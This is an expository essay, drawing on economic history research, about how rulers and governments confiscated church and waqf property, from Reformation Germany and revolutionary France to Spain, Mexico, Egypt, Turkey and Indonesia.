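Of the 18 Protestant territories that Cantoni and colleagues list, 16 show clear signs that the ruler enriched himself. Territories that reformed before 1540 closed an unweighted average of 79% of their monasteries, compared with 51% for those that reformed later. Some of that gap must exist because the early reformers had more time to close them.

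The Protestant theologians wanted monastic wealth to pay for pastors, schools and poor relief, and would let a ruler use only what was left over. Electoral Saxony, where Luther lived, did put monastic wealth into a common chest for orphans and the poor. But when the theologians drafted an agreement to reserve the confiscated land for church purposes, the rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected it. The theologians could not insist because they depended on the princes for protection.

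Most princes kept much of the land, so they did not have thousands of private buyers to defend the seizure for them. The Catholic Church sued to recover the land in the Empire's highest court. Protestant theologians answered with long memoranda that cited the Church's own law to argue that a prince was a lawful guardian of church property and was merely saving it from misuse. When the court purged its Protestant jurists, the princes lost confidence in it and in 1530 formed a military alliance, the Schmalkaldic League. One of the League's main purposes was to keep the former church property, and its official position paper of 1540 discusses property before doctrine. The League fought the Catholic emperor in 1546–47 and lost, but the settlement that followed effectively accepted the earlier transfers. By 1555 the Empire had recognised each prince's right to choose his territory's religion.

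### Careers and palaces

If the model is right, the Church should also have become less attractive to educated people, who could now see that there was more money elsewhere. Cantoni and colleagues tested this with records of German university graduates. They compared universities that became Protestant with those that stayed Catholic, before and after 1517, so that anything affecting both groups equally would cancel out.

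Before the Reformation, about 57% of graduates took a first job in the Church. Afterwards, that share fell by 11 to 13 percentage points more at Protestant universities than at Catholic ones. The share going into administration, initially around 10%, rose by 5 points more at Protestant universities, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Students at Protestant universities also became less likely to prepare for church careers. Theology made up about a tenth of degrees before 1517 but less than 2% at Protestant universities afterwards. At Catholic universities, its share also fell but had recovered by 1600.

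Buildings give a rougher measure of where the money went. After 1550, when the princes' hold on the land was secure, a Protestant territory started about 1.5 more secular buildings per decade than a Catholic one, after allowing for what each had built before the Reformation. That is a large increase over the earlier average of 2.2. Palaces and administrative buildings account for much of it, while military construction hardly rose. This is only limited evidence against the idea that the princes simply needed money for war, since most of the cost of a 16th-century war was soldiers' pay.

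Catholic towns whose nearest neighbour was Protestant built almost as many secular buildings after 1550 as Protestant towns did. The difference appears only in Catholic towns further from the border. Evidently, a Catholic ruler could get better terms from his church without converting, as long as Protestantism was close enough to make the threat of converting believable.

### Did wealth or lost legitimacy set off the closures?

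Growing wealth seems a poor explanation for when the monasteries of England and Germany were closed. Monasteries had been rich for centuries in both places, and neither group seems to have been growing much by the time of the closures. The number of German monasteries was flat before 1517, and they were, if anything, somewhat denser around the towns that stayed Catholic. These counts of houses don't measure wealth directly, and Cantoni and colleagues do not test whether richer monasteries made a ruler more likely to convert.

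Three German territories help identify the cause, because the timing of closures there depended on who was ruling. Joachim I of Brandenburg, a staunch Catholic, made his son promise in writing to remain one. After Joachim died in 1535, his son broke the promise and closures followed. In Ducal Saxony, the Catholic Duke Georg was arranging to leave his land to a Catholic instead of his Protestant brother, but he died in 1539 before he could complete the arrangements, and closures accelerated at once. In Württemberg, almost no monasteries closed under Catholic rule, but the exiled Protestant Duke Ulrich took many of them almost immediately after he returned in 1534. Württemberg is the weakest example, since Ulrich recovered his duchy by force and had a war to pay for. In the other two territories, the monasteries' wealth did not change in the weeks around the ruler's death.

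England allows another comparison, between institutions of similar wealth in the same crisis. The bishop of Winchester had an income of about £3,900 a year in 1535, and Glastonbury, among the richest abbeys in the country, had about £3,300. Henry hanged the abbot of Glastonbury and took everything the abbey owned, but he left the bishopric in place. The crown did push bishops into unfavourable exchanges of land, so they were not entirely safe. But it needed bishops, unlike monks, to run the new national church and preach obedience to its head.

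Being small did not protect religious houses either. The Crown closed those worth less than £200 first, and the friars, who owned very little land, lost their houses in 1538. In 1547 the government of Edward VI, Henry's Protestant son, took the chantries, thousands of small endowments, often supporting a single priest, that funded masses to help the dead in purgatory. Protestants had rejected the doctrine of purgatory, so they saw no purpose in chantries. Among the religious endowments of Tudor England, usefulness to the government predicted survival much better than wealth did.

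Henry probably would not have gone to this trouble for poor monasteries. Their income was larger than the crown's own, which gave him a strong reason to move from taxing the monasteries to confiscating them. But this supports only the weaker version of the claim, that wealth affects who the victim is. The same wealth was there in 1410, and in 1449 when the government was close to bankruptcy, and the crown did not seize it.

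A better reply is that the monasteries' wealth helped to destroy their legitimacy. A German declaration of the 1520s complained that the monasteries "bring into their own possession all the goods of the world" and resolved to close them all. Luther's first target was the sale of indulgences, payments that were supposed to shorten a soul's time in purgatory, and Cantoni and colleagues do not rule out economic causes of the Reformation itself. Resentment could build for generations until a preacher with access to a printing press gave it a theological justification. That would support a loose form of the self-limiting claim, though one with no predictable timing. The resentment also fell on the Church as a whole, so a modest priory that had acquired nothing for two hundred years suffered for the reputation of its rich neighbours.

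## The sale of Church land in France, Spain and Mexico

Between 1789 and 1860, governments in France, Spain and Mexico took over most of the Catholic Church's land and began selling it to private buyers. Historians call this disentailment, because it forces the sale of land that rarely or never changes hands. Henry VIII had cited the sins of monks to justify closing the small monasteries, but the new governments objected to perpetual ownership itself. They thought that an institution that never dies, however small or well behaved, should not hold land, and by the 1850s they were applying this rule to hospitals, schools and indigenous villages.

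### The French debt and the clergy's title

In 1788 payments on the royal debt made up about half of the French government's spending. Louis XVI could not get new taxes approved, so he summoned the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. In June 1789 its deputies declared themselves a National Assembly, and that summer many people stopped paying taxes. The deputies did not want to repudiate the debt, because many of their supporters had lent the king money. In October Talleyrand, the bishop of Autun, proposed paying the debt with the Church's property.

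Jacques-Guillaume Thouret, a lawyer from Normandy, supplied the legal theory. He argued that individuals and their rights exist before the law, while a corporation exists only because the law created it and shares the rights of individuals through a legal fiction. In his view, since the nation can abolish a corporation without committing murder, it can withdraw its permission to own land without committing theft.

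The abbé Maury replied that if the deputies traced the Church's title back to its origins, the people would soon do the same with everybody else's. Another priest, the abbé d'Eymar, argued on 13 October, in a speech printed in the Archives parlementaires, that a clergyman without a living from Church property would have had to claim one from his family's estate. Many priests had in effect given up an inheritance for a Church income, and they were individuals, whose rights Thouret claimed to respect. Even if the clergy held their land only by permission, as Thouret held, donors had given it to particular parishes and hospitals, and it is not obvious why the nation had a better claim than the donors' heirs.

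The Assembly passed the decree on 2 November by 568 votes to 346, with 40 void, according to Camus's *Décret du 2 novembre 1789 sur les biens ecclésiastiques*. It put all Church property "at the disposal of the nation", wording that left its ownership unstated. In return the nation had to pay for worship, support the clergy and relieve the poor, and every parish priest was to receive at least 1,200 livres a year and a house.

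In the same session a deputy had offered a milder plan. Monasteries with fewer than twelve monks would merge, and the provinces would sell the spare buildings. The clergy would borrow 400 million livres by issuing notes at 5% interest, secured on all Church property. People could use the notes to pay taxes or buy Church land. Most of the land would stay off the market until each province had provided for its parishes and set up a charity fund in every town. The Assembly wanted more than a loan, but it kept the idea of the notes.

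### Paper money backed by abbeys

In December 1789 the Assembly decided to sell Church and Crown land worth 400 million livres, and it issued notes called assignats for the same amount. The government gave them to its creditors. A creditor could use an assignat to bid for a farm at auction, or pass it on to someone who wanted to buy land. The government planned to burn each note when it came back, so that the notes would go out of circulation as the land was sold.

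This arrangement created defenders of the confiscation faster than Henry VIII's sales had. A merchant who would never have bid for an abbey still held notes that would lose their value if the Church got its abbeys back. From April 1790 everyone had to accept assignats as money, which gave most people who handled cash a stake in the confiscation. Buyers had even more to lose. They could get farmland for as little as 12% down, with twelve years to pay the rest.

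The assignats could keep their value only if the government didn't issue more of them than its land was worth, but from 1792 it had a European war to pay for. By early 1796 it had issued about 45 billion livres of assignats, and they were worth less than 1% of their face value. In *The Effects of Land Redistribution*, Finley, Franck and Johnson (2020) find no evidence that the central government recovered much from the sales. In 1797 the government repudiated two-thirds of its debt anyway, and the creditors the Assembly had taken the land to repay lost most of their money.

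The buyers did very well. One who still owed 6,000 livres on a farm in the summer of 1795 could clear the debt with paper money worth less than 600 livres in silver. The coalition survived the collapse of the currency because by then the land had private owners, and no later ruler dared to remove them. Napoleon restored public Catholic worship and agreed to pay the clergy in the Concordat of 1801, his treaty with the pope. In return, the pope promised that neither he nor his successors would disturb the buyers of Church land. The Bourbon kings confirmed the sales again when they returned in 1814. In 1825 they compensated nobles whose estates the Revolution had sold, but gave the Church nothing for its land.

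### Who had the land and who bought it

Estimates of the Church's share of French land before 1789 range from 6% to 10%. The revolutionaries sold more than 700,000 Church properties, covering about 6.5% of the country. Among the 194 districts for which Finley and colleagues have figures, the Church's share ranged from zero to 40%, with the highest share around Cambrai in the north. The Church owned about a third of the land inside Toulouse but only 3% inside Limoges. Its holdings were often scattered. Around Caudebec in Normandy, it owned 5% of the land, but 132 of the 136 parishes contained at least one Church plot.

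Local governments auctioned the land, which favoured people with money. Counts by the historians Bodinier and Teyssier, which Finley and colleagues reproduce, show how much more the average bourgeois bought. For Bernay and Limoux, the middle columns cover only the richest bourgeois.

| District | Bourgeois buyers | Their share of the land sold | Peasant buyers | Their share of the land sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
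| Bernay | 27 | 39% | 350 | 33% |
| Limoux | 41 | 53% | 170 | 15% |
| Les Andelys | 223 | 49% | 221 | 21% |

In Bernay, a rich buyer bought about 15 times as much land as a peasant. Peasants did better in a few places, such as the district of Coiron, where they bought more than half of the land sold. Some speculators later divided their purchases and resold them, so Bodinier and Teyssier think peasants gained land overall. But Finley and colleagues think the auctions mostly preserved big holdings.

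### Did the sales improve French farming?

Every district got the Revolution's new property laws at the same time, but the amount of Church land for sale varied greatly between districts. Finley and colleagues used this variation to test whether the sales themselves had an effect. They compared districts within the same region, controlling for soil and for access to markets in 1789.

A district where the Church had owned ten percentage points more of the land had wheat yields about 9% higher in 1841. By 1852 it left nearly four percentage points less of its land fallow. It also had about 1.6 more manufacturers of drainage pipes nearby, compared with an average of 5.4. Before the Revolution several people often had rights over the same field, such as a share of the crop or a fee for using the mill, and anyone who wanted to drain it had to bargain with all of them. The researchers argue that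 the auctions ended these overlapping rights at once, while owners elsewhere took decades to untangle them. The advantage had disappeared by 1875, which fits this explanation.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. France had no systematic farm survey before 1841, so nobody can check whether districts with more Church land already had better yields before the sales. Finley and colleagues therefore also predicted the amount of Church land from the distance to the nearest bishop's seat, since nearly all the bishoprics dated from before 1200. That method gives effects up to six times as large, which is hard to believe and suggests that being near a bishop's town helped farmers in some other way. When they used a technique that gives less weight to extreme districts, the effect on yields in 1841 fell by about half. The sales seem to have given districts with more Church land a modest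 head start for a few decades, a smaller benefit than Heldring and colleagues claimed for the English sales.

### Spain pays for its wars

Spain began with charities in 1798, when the government of Charles IV, which was at war with Britain, ordered the sale of land belonging to hospitals, poorhouses and religious brotherhoods and promised them 3% interest on the proceeds. These were far from the richest religious owners in Spain, but they may have been the easiest to take land from. HistoryLab's *Disentailed assets sold in Castile-La Mancha, 1836-1844* dates two further waves to 1836–44 and 1855–95. The jurist Tomás y Valiente, quoted in Wikipedia's *Spanish confiscation*, included the repayment of government debt in his definition of the whole process.

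The second wave of sales funded a civil war. In 1833 Don Carlos, the late king's brother, claimed the throne from his infant niece Isabella II, and much of the clergy sympathised with him. Isabella's prime minister, Juan Álvarez Mendizábal, closed most of the monasteries and in February 1836 put their land up for sale. In the decree's preamble, which Searching in History's *Doc Recap* (2025) translates, he presented the sales as keeping a solemn promise to the holders of the national debt. He also told Isabella's mother, the regent, that he wanted the sales to create a large family of owners whose comfort would depend on her side winning.

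Buyers could pay in government bonds, which the state accepted at face value. If bonds were trading at 30% of face value, a buyer could pay for a 100,000-real farm with bonds that cost 30,000 reales. The state would cancel 100,000 reales of debt but receive no cash for its army. These terms suited people who already owned bonds or had the money to buy them, and were of little use to a farm labourer.

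Isabella's side won the war in 1840. Her government extended the sales to the land of parishes and cathedrals in 1841 but stopped them in 1844, when more conservative ministers came to power. In a concordat of 1851, the pope accepted the sales already made, as earlier popes had done for Mary I and Napoleon.

Four years later the finance minister, Pascual Madoz, started again with a much broader law. It put up for sale the land of the state, the clergy, the crusading orders, the brotherhoods, the charities, the schools and the towns, including town commons. It also covered all other property in mortmain, whether or not earlier laws had ordered its sale. Towns and charities received government bonds in exchange, so they kept an income as long as the government paid the interest. Some sales under this law took place as late as the 1920s.

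Men who already had land or capital bought much of the Church's land. HistoryLab claims that the people who already owned the land bought it back, but that can't be true of the monks. In Andalusia and Extremadura the big estates remained, and most labourers still worked for a daily wage.

### Mexico bans a whole class of owner

The Mexican law of 25 June 1856 stated the principle most clearly. Miguel Lerdo de Tejada, the finance minister, drafted it for a liberal government that had just overthrown the dictator Santa Anna. The full text, in Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ley de Desamortización de Bienes de la Iglesia y de Corporaciones*, covers religious communities, brotherhoods, parishes, town councils, colleges and any other body "of perpetual or indefinite duration". From then on, none of them could own or manage real estate except the buildings they used for their work.

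The law offered each property to the sitting tenant, at a price that made the current rent equal to 6% interest, so a house that rented for 60 pesos a year cost 1,000. Instead of paying the 1,000 pesos up front, the tenant could leave it as a mortgage on the house and go on paying 60 pesos a year to the same convent, now as interest. The government took a 5% tax on the transfer, and a buyer who acted within a month could pay half the tax in government bonds. A tenant who did nothing for three months lost his right, and anyone who reported the property could claim it. A tenant who refused on religious principle to buy from the Church might therefore end up renting from a neighbour who had claimed the house.

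In a circular to the state governors, Lerdo contrasted his law with the violent measures of other countries. He wrote that the government could have taken the property for itself but preferred to let the corporations keep their income. That was generous by the standards of this history, but the income was now fixed. If rents rose by 2% a year, land would bring in twice as much after 35 years, while the mortgage would still pay 60 pesos. If the new owner defaulted, the law let the convent demand an auction but not take back the house. The convent could put any money it received into company shares. Lerdo wanted to free the land from Church ownership, and he was willing to let the Church hold its wealth in other forms.

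The bishops rejected the law and threatened buyers with excommunication. In early 1858 conservatives overthrew the government, annulled the law and began three years of civil war. The liberal president, Benito Juárez, retreated to the port of Veracruz, and on 12 July 1859 he nationalised everything the clergy owned. According to INEHRM's *Ley de Nacionalización de Bienes Eclesiásticos*, he accused the clergy in his decree of starting the war and paying for it with money the faithful had given for pious purposes. This time the government took mortgages and shares as well as land. Juárez also dissolved the male orders and offered 500 pesos to each monk who did not resist. Anyone who bought property from the clergy without government permission had to give it up and pay a fine, and witnesses to the sale faced up to four years in prison.

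CNDH (2024), Mexico's human rights commission, says that the nationalisation took away the money the conservatives had used to fight the war. The Church's wealth mattered here because it could pay for an army. A rich church that stayed neutral might have kept its mortgages longer.

The buyers kept their land even after their side lost the capital again. In 1864 a French army and the Mexican conservatives installed the Austrian archduke Maximilian as emperor in Mexico City. The pope's envoy asked him to give back the Church's property, but he upheld the sales that had complied with the law.

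### Indigenous villages

Many indigenous villages owned land in common, and the law of 1856 treated them as corporations like any other. It exempted *ejidos* (the commons around a settlement) and other land in public use, but not the plots that villages shared out among families or rented to outsiders. The constitution of 1857 repeated the ban on corporate landowning without mentioning *ejidos*, which left their exemption in doubt.

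Fraser's *La política de desamortización en las comunidades indígenas, 1856-1871* shows that liberals had been attacking common land for decades before Lerdo's law. The Spanish parliament ordered most of it divided in 1813, and by 1829 about a dozen Mexican states had passed similar laws, though they may not have enforced them. In 1851 a liberal politician called common landholding "a kind of communism". Liberals believed that Indians would prosper once they became individual owners with the same rights as everyone else. Andrés Molina Enríquez, an early 20th-century writer, instead believed that Lerdo had included civil corporations only to disguise an attack on the Church.

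Historians disagree about how much the villages lost. In 1915, the revolutionary leader Venustiano Carranza ordered the return of land wrongfully taken since the law of 1856, and historians long treated the law simply as robbery. Escobar Ohmstede (2012), in *La desamortización de tierras civiles corporativas en México*, thinks this is true of some regions but much too simple for the whole country. Some villagers lost their plots because they could not afford the survey and the title deed. Others borrowed the money from a rich neighbour and signed the land over to him almost at once. But many kept their plots and left them to their children. Some villages registered the land in their residents' names and went on running it together, and local officials faked sales.

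### Schools, the poor and civil war

The French decree of 1789 made the nation responsible for the poor, but the nation was bankrupt. Bible Hub's *Church Property Seized in France*, a devotional page, says the seized endowments had supported schools, hospitals and almsgiving, among other things. The page favors the Church, but later laws support its account. The revolutionaries ordered the sale of the colleges' endowments in 1793 and took over the hospitals' property in 1794. Two years later a new government returned to the hospitals whatever the state had not yet sold.

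Once the French state was paying the clergy, the Assembly treated them as public officials. It redrew their dioceses, had voters elect their bishops and demanded an oath of loyalty, which about half the parish clergy refused. Jervis, in *The Gallican Church and the Revolution*, calls the Church of these years "a house divided against itself". In 1793 the Vendée, in the west, rose against the government. Anger over the priests had already turned people there against it, and conscription set off the revolt. Estimates of the dead run to around 200,000.

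In Mexico the seizure did not even repair the government's finances. Juárez won the civil war at the end of 1860, but he sold much of the Church's property cheaply and in a hurry. In July 1861 he had to stop payments on the foreign debt, which gave France its pretext to invade.

### Why staying small did not help

Earlier rulers had confiscated selectively. Henry VIII left the bishoprics standing, and the Chinese emperor Shizong spared officially recognized monasteries. In France, Spain and Mexico, the law eventually covered almost anything that held land and had no natural lifespan. If a Spanish abbot had tried to protect 10,000 hectares by dividing them among a hundred small brotherhoods, the Madoz law would still have put all the land up for sale, and each brotherhood would have had fewer allies to argue for an exemption.

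Giving up the perpetual form, at least on paper, did help, as when Mexican villages put land in their residents' names. Company shares protected the Mexican Church's money for only three years. The French revolutionaries also removed that option from 1793 to 1795 by banning joint-stock companies.

The timing also weighs against another version of the self-limiting claim, that the total amount of land in mortmain provokes a seizure regardless of each owner's share. A royal edict of 1749 had already stopped the French Church from acquiring land without permission, forty years before the seizure. The sales of 1789, 1798 and 1836 and the nationalisation of 1859 all came during a bankruptcy or a war, as the fiscal explanation predicts.

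The Mexican law of 1856 fits that explanation less well, because Lerdo chose not to raise quick revenue through confiscation. He seems to have cared how much land the corporations held, but his complaint was that they kept it off the market. That applied as much to a village that had farmed the same fields for three centuries as to a monastery that was still buying land.

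## Islamic endowments: a shelter from seizure that was itself seized

From the 8th century, rich Muslims in the Middle East put much of their land and buildings into waqfs. A waqf is an Islamic endowment whose property must serve a stated purpose for ever and cannot lawfully be sold. Many founders seem to have chosen waqfs because rulers were reluctant to seize their property, so waqfs are a good test of whether sacred status can protect a perpetual holder. That status mostly protected them for about a thousand years, but between 1812 and 1957 governments in Egypt and Turkey took control of most waqf property.

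### How a waqf works

A Muslim founded a waqf by declaring that the income from some property would pay for a particular service forever. The Qur'an does not mention the practice, so jurists relied on a tradition about Omar, later the second caliph, which Schoenblum (1999) reproduces in *The Role of Legal Doctrine in the Decline of the Islamic Waqf*. Omar asks Muhammad what to do with some valuable land at Khaybar, and Muhammad suggests making it inalienable and giving away the profit. Omar does so, on condition that no one sells the land, gives it away or inherits it.

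The founder's deed usually appointed a caretaker to collect the rents, hire the staff and deliver the service. A judge supervised the caretaker and could dismiss him for embezzlement, but neither was supposed to change the endowment's purpose. In *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* (2013), the economist Timur Kuran writes that founders customarily went to court to demand changes to their own deeds and lost, which left a record that the terms were permanent. Deeds also threatened anyone who interfered. One from about 913, quoted in *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Politics* (Bazzi, Koehler-Derrick and Marx 2019), warns of a violent death or hellfire.

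A waqf could fund almost any lawful service. Kuran's earlier article *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) mentions waqfs for hospitals, guild picnics, rare roses and storks, and one for a lighthouse on the Romanian coast. In 1552 Hürrem, the wife of Sultan Suleiman the Magnificent, endowed a soup kitchen in Jerusalem with property that included 26 villages, 11 flour mills and two soap factories. In a family waqf, most of the benefit went to the founder's relatives. Jurists accepted this as long as the property would ultimately serve a religious or charitable purpose.

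Most waqfs did not compound their wealth. The tradition about Omar allows the caretaker to eat from the income but not to accumulate it, so a waqf usually stayed about as large as its founder had made it. The total holdings of waqfs grew because people kept founding new ones, while the old ones rarely gave up land. Egyptians registered more than twice as many new waqfs in the 18th century as in the 17th. If growth provoked seizure here, it was the growth of the waqf system as a whole.

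The size of that system is uncertain. Writers often repeat that waqfs held three-quarters of Turkey's land. Kuran gives this figure for 1923 in the earlier article, but in the later one he dates it to 1800 and traces it to an 1853 compilation of officials' opinions. Statistical samples from Anatolia, the Asian part of Turkey, give lower figures. Waqfs there received 27% of tax revenue in 1530, almost the same share in the 17th century and 16% in the 19th. These shares are still large, because only about half of all taxes came from land and buildings.

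### Why a ruler would leave a waqf alone

Kuran starts from the fact that nobody could make a sultan keep a promise to respect private property, and in an emergency he often broke it. For the same reason, his subjects would not lend him much money. By the 8th century the richest Muslims included many landowners in Syria and Iraq. They could not hide land as a merchant could hide coins, so they needed some way to restrain the ruler.

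A waqf protected property from seizure by making it sacred. A ruler who took a private owner's farm looked greedy, but taking a farm from a mosque's endowment also damaged his reputation for piety, which he depended on. Economists call this a credible commitment because the ruler would lose something he values by breaking the promise. Each ruler who left waqfs alone also made a later seizure more shocking.

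The state lost taxes by this arrangement, but Kuran argues that it let waqfs spread because the officials who could have stopped them were founders themselves. In 18th-century Turkey, members of the ruling class founded 80% to 90% of all waqfs. They had the most property to shelter, and a sultan who turned against an official could take everything the official owned. In return for the protection, founders had to provide services that subjects would otherwise have expected their rulers to provide.

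Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founder must spend 30% of a waqf's income on strangers, and that there is a 5% chance a ruler will seize the waqf during the next generation. The family can then expect to keep 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%, of the income. It would do better to keep the land as ordinary private property unless the chance of losing that land is above about 33%. Where private property is safe, then, hardly anyone should found a waqf just for protection.

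The pattern across cities roughly fits the idea that people used waqfs to protect property from seizure. In 17th-century Bursa, where officials seldom lost their property, only a small share of new waqfs were family ones. High officials in Istanbul were in much more danger at the time, which seems to have encouraged them to found family waqfs.

But people also founded family waqfs to avoid inheritance rules. Islamic law reserves two-thirds of an estate for particular relatives in fixed shares, and a waqf let the founder choose the beneficiaries instead. In Nablus, in Palestine, only 12% of the family waqfs founded between 1800 and 1860 included daughters, compared with 98% in Tripoli, in Lebanon. A Nablus father who wanted his sons to have all the land would have founded a waqf even under a sultan who never seized property. The popularity of family waqfs is therefore a poor measure of how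 much people feared seizure.

Some officials took state land, or somebody else's, and endowed it to make the theft harder to reverse. This later gave rulers an argument for seizing endowments, since a waqf was void if its founder had never owned the property.

### The price of permanence

If a founder endows an inn for caravans and the trade route moves two centuries later, the caretaker can't spend the money on a port and may maintain an empty inn for years. Eventually the waqf's assets go to the poor, because jurists made poor relief the fallback purpose of every waqf.

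Waqfs also lost wealth in ways that had nothing to do with rulers. Some founders endowed cash for the caretaker to lend, often at a rate fixed in the deed. When market rates rose, caretakers in 18th-century Bursa borrowed from their own waqfs and lent the money at a profit to moneylenders in Istanbul and Ankara. Only about a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century. Waqfs that owned land lost it to their tenants. The law limited leases to three years, but caretakers kept renewing them until the tenants' descendants claimed to be the owners.

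Some scholars think the system was flexible enough, because caretakers could exploit a vague deed or find a friendly judge. Kuran replies that such evasions were costly and gave waqfs a reputation for corruption. By the 18th century Hürrem's soup kitchen was paying some of the richest families in Jerusalem, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto its payroll.

The rules also made it hard for waqfs to resist confiscation. As Kuran explains, a waqf could not pool its resources with another waqf or join a lasting political coalition, and its beneficiaries had no say in who ran it. At the end of the 18th century, the Ottoman Empire had about 20,000 waqfs, which all stood to lose from confiscation but could not lawfully unite against it.

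### Seizures that did not last

In the 250 years before 1517, six of Egypt's Mamluk sultans tried to confiscate major waqfs to raise money. Judges opposed them, and the attempts mostly failed.

The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II went further. In the 1470s he dissolved scores of waqfs and converted hundreds of their villages into state land. He needed resources for his army and a huge building programme, and he was also breaking the power of the old Turkish noble families of Anatolia. Much of the land went to cavalrymen, who held it only as long as they served. The seizure caused so much anger that it affected his sons' struggle for the throne after he died in 1481. The winner, Bayezid II, gave the land back.

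Bayezid could please the families and clerics who had lost their waqfs by returning them, because Mehmed had created few permanent owners. A cavalryman who lost a village could hope for another elsewhere. Mary I could not do the same in England, because Henry VIII had sold much of the land he seized and taking it back would have ruined the buyers.

When the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, they demanded documents proving the legitimacy of every waqf and claimed substantial properties this way. They also made a show of respecting the waqfs that passed, and later reversed many of their decisions. Rulers rarely admitted to taking sacred property. They said that the founder had never owned it, or that it had always belonged to the state.

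These episodes suggest that sacred status made seizure harder but not impossible. They also fit the fiscal explanation better than the self-limiting claim, because most followed a war, a conquest or a change of dynasty. Waqfs received almost the same share of Anatolia's taxes in the 17th century as in 1530, even though the palace adviser Koçi Bey urged the state in 1630 to abolish all family waqfs. Kuran thinks this advice shaped policy in the long run, but for two centuries the sultans acted on it only piecemeal.

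### Muhammad Ali and the endowments ministry

Muhammad Ali, who became the Ottoman governor of Egypt in 1805 and ruled it almost independently, wanted a modern army and needed land revenue to pay for it. In 1809 he began taxing endowed farmland that had been exempt and asked its holders for their title deeds. The clerics of Cairo protested. Muhammad Ali exiled their leader, Umar Makram, who had helped bring him to power, and won over several of the others.

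Between 1812 and 1814 he took about 600,000 feddans (some 250,000 hectares) of endowed land, around a fifth of Egypt's farmland. He promised to maintain the mosques and to pay the holders pensions. Most of this was land whose taxes earlier rulers had assigned to pious uses, so he could claim it had never stopped belonging to the state. He left most endowed houses and shops alone. In 1846 he banned new waqfs, though a successor soon lifted the ban.

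In Istanbul in June 1826, Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, an old infantry corps that had overthrown several sultans, sometimes in alliance with the clerics. Later that year he set up a ministry of endowments, which took over the management of the imperial waqfs and gradually of many others. The waqfs kept their legal title, but the ministry collected their income and the treasury could use the surplus, partly for the new army. This was closer to a tax with no fixed rate than to Muhammad Ali's confiscation. The sums were potentially large, since waqf income had equalled about a third of the state's revenue a generation earlier. Senior clerics had supported the sultan against the Janissaries, but without the corps they had no armed ally if they wanted to resist him.

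From 1839 a wider programme of reform brought more interference with waqfs. European governments encouraged it because their citizens could not buy waqf land. From the 1850s new city governments could take waqf property in return for compensation.

Kuran argues that these takings were possible because waqfs had lost public respect. They could not deliver services such as piped water to individual houses, and their corruption was common knowledge. His evidence for the complaints is good, but corruption seems too old to explain the timing. In 14th-century Iran, corrupt caretakers had already captured nearly all the assets of Shiraz's 500 waqfs. Rulers in the 19th century, unlike earlier ones, had European armies to fear and copy, and had defeated the people at home who used to stop them. Schoenblum also blames the law's rigidity for most of the decline, but he attributes some of it to political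 movements that wanted control of private capital. Yaqeen Institute's *Financing Kindness as a Society* puts much more weight on the state, describing Westernising governments that took over a uniquely Islamic institution and in some cases deliberately destroyed it.

### Turkey and Egypt end the old system

On 3 March 1924 the new Turkish republic abolished the caliphate, closed the religious schools and replaced the endowments ministry with a government directorate. In early 1925 Sheikh Said, a leader of a Muslim mystical order, led a revolt in the Kurdish southeast in which religious and national grievances were hard to separate. The army crushed the revolt, and the government hanged him and used its emergency powers against the orders' dervish lodges, many of which depended on waqf income. It shut the lodges that year. Under the civil code of 1926, people could no longer found waqfs under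 Islamic law. The government's main aim was to remove religion as a rival source of authority, although it also sold a good deal of waqf property.

In Egypt, waqfs still held about an eighth of the cultivated land in the 1920s. Army officers took power in July 1952, and in September they limited each landowner to 200 feddans, about 84 hectares. Within days they also abolished family waqfs, which landowners might otherwise have used to get round the limit. The beneficiaries became ordinary owners. Few of them had much reason to fight this disentailment, because their shares were worth more to them once they could sell them.

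The charitable waqfs did worse. In 1953 the government put them under its endowments ministry, which it allowed to redirect their income. In 1957 it transferred their farmland to the land reform agency in exchange for bonds. By then, hardly anyone could openly oppose the officers. One decree could end thousands of waqfs on the same day, which is partly why people disagree over what their disappearance proves about the yearly risk of seizure.

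### How Indonesian landowners used the exemption

In 1960, Indonesia's President Sukarno faced the same problem as the Egyptian officers. His land reform limited how much farmland a household could own, and the limit was lower in more densely populated districts. In districts with more than 400 people per square kilometre, it was 5 hectares of irrigated land or 6 of dry land. In districts with 251 to 400, it was 7.5 or 9. The state would pay for the surplus, mostly in promissory notes, and an owner who refused would get nothing and go to prison for three months.

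Islamic leaders objected, and Sukarno did not want to fight them, so the law exempted waqfs that served a religious purpose, but not family waqfs. A landowner could still keep his surplus land from the peasant organisations by giving it to a mosque or school. He could make the gift by telling a cleric in front of a witness, and some owners backdated it. An Islamic boarding school at Gontor, in Java, had 25 hectares before the reform and received about 240 more from landowners who would otherwise have lost them. In 1964 a communist peasant group tried to stop the school from using the land, but it apparently had no legal case.

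Bazzi and colleagues wanted to know how common it was for landowners to use waqfs to escape seizure. Richer or more devout districts might have had more waqfs anyway, so the researchers compared districts just above and just below the limit of 400 people per square kilometre. A farm of 5 to 9 hectares was at risk above that density but safe below it. If owners used waqfs to escape, districts with many such farms should have more waqf land above the limit, and the number of farms should matter less below it. The researchers illustrate this with four districts.

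| District | People per km² | Farms of 5–9 hectares | At risk? | Waqf share of zoned land in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampang | 396 | 72 | No | 2.0% |
| Malang | 399 | 403 | No | 3.8% |
| Klungkung | 414 | 21 | Yes | 2.3% |
| Bogor | 415 | 297 | Yes | 9.2% |

The gap between districts with many of these farms and districts with few is 1.8 percentage points below the line and 6.9 above it. The example exaggerates the result, because Klungkung is on Bali, where most people are Hindus and would not found a waqf. But the full analysis covers 191 districts, and the findings hold when Bazzi and colleagues compare only districts in the same province.

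For every 100 additional farms at risk in a district, its villages had about 20% more waqf land four decades later. The timing also fits, because new mosques in the exposed districts received no more land than new mosques elsewhere between 1920 and 1959, but received more in the 1960s.

Some of the other estimates are surprisingly large. Every 100 farms at risk are associated with three more mosques per village, against an average of about four. With some 260 villages to a district, that is more than seven extra mosques for every farm at risk, so the original gifts can explain only a small part of the increase. Bazzi and colleagues suggest that graduates of the new schools went home and founded more schools and mosques, as happened at Gontor. Alternatively, the estimate may partly reflect some other difference between the districts. Only 58 of them were above the line, and the researchers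 had to estimate the number of farms of 5 to 9 hectares because the census did not record them separately.

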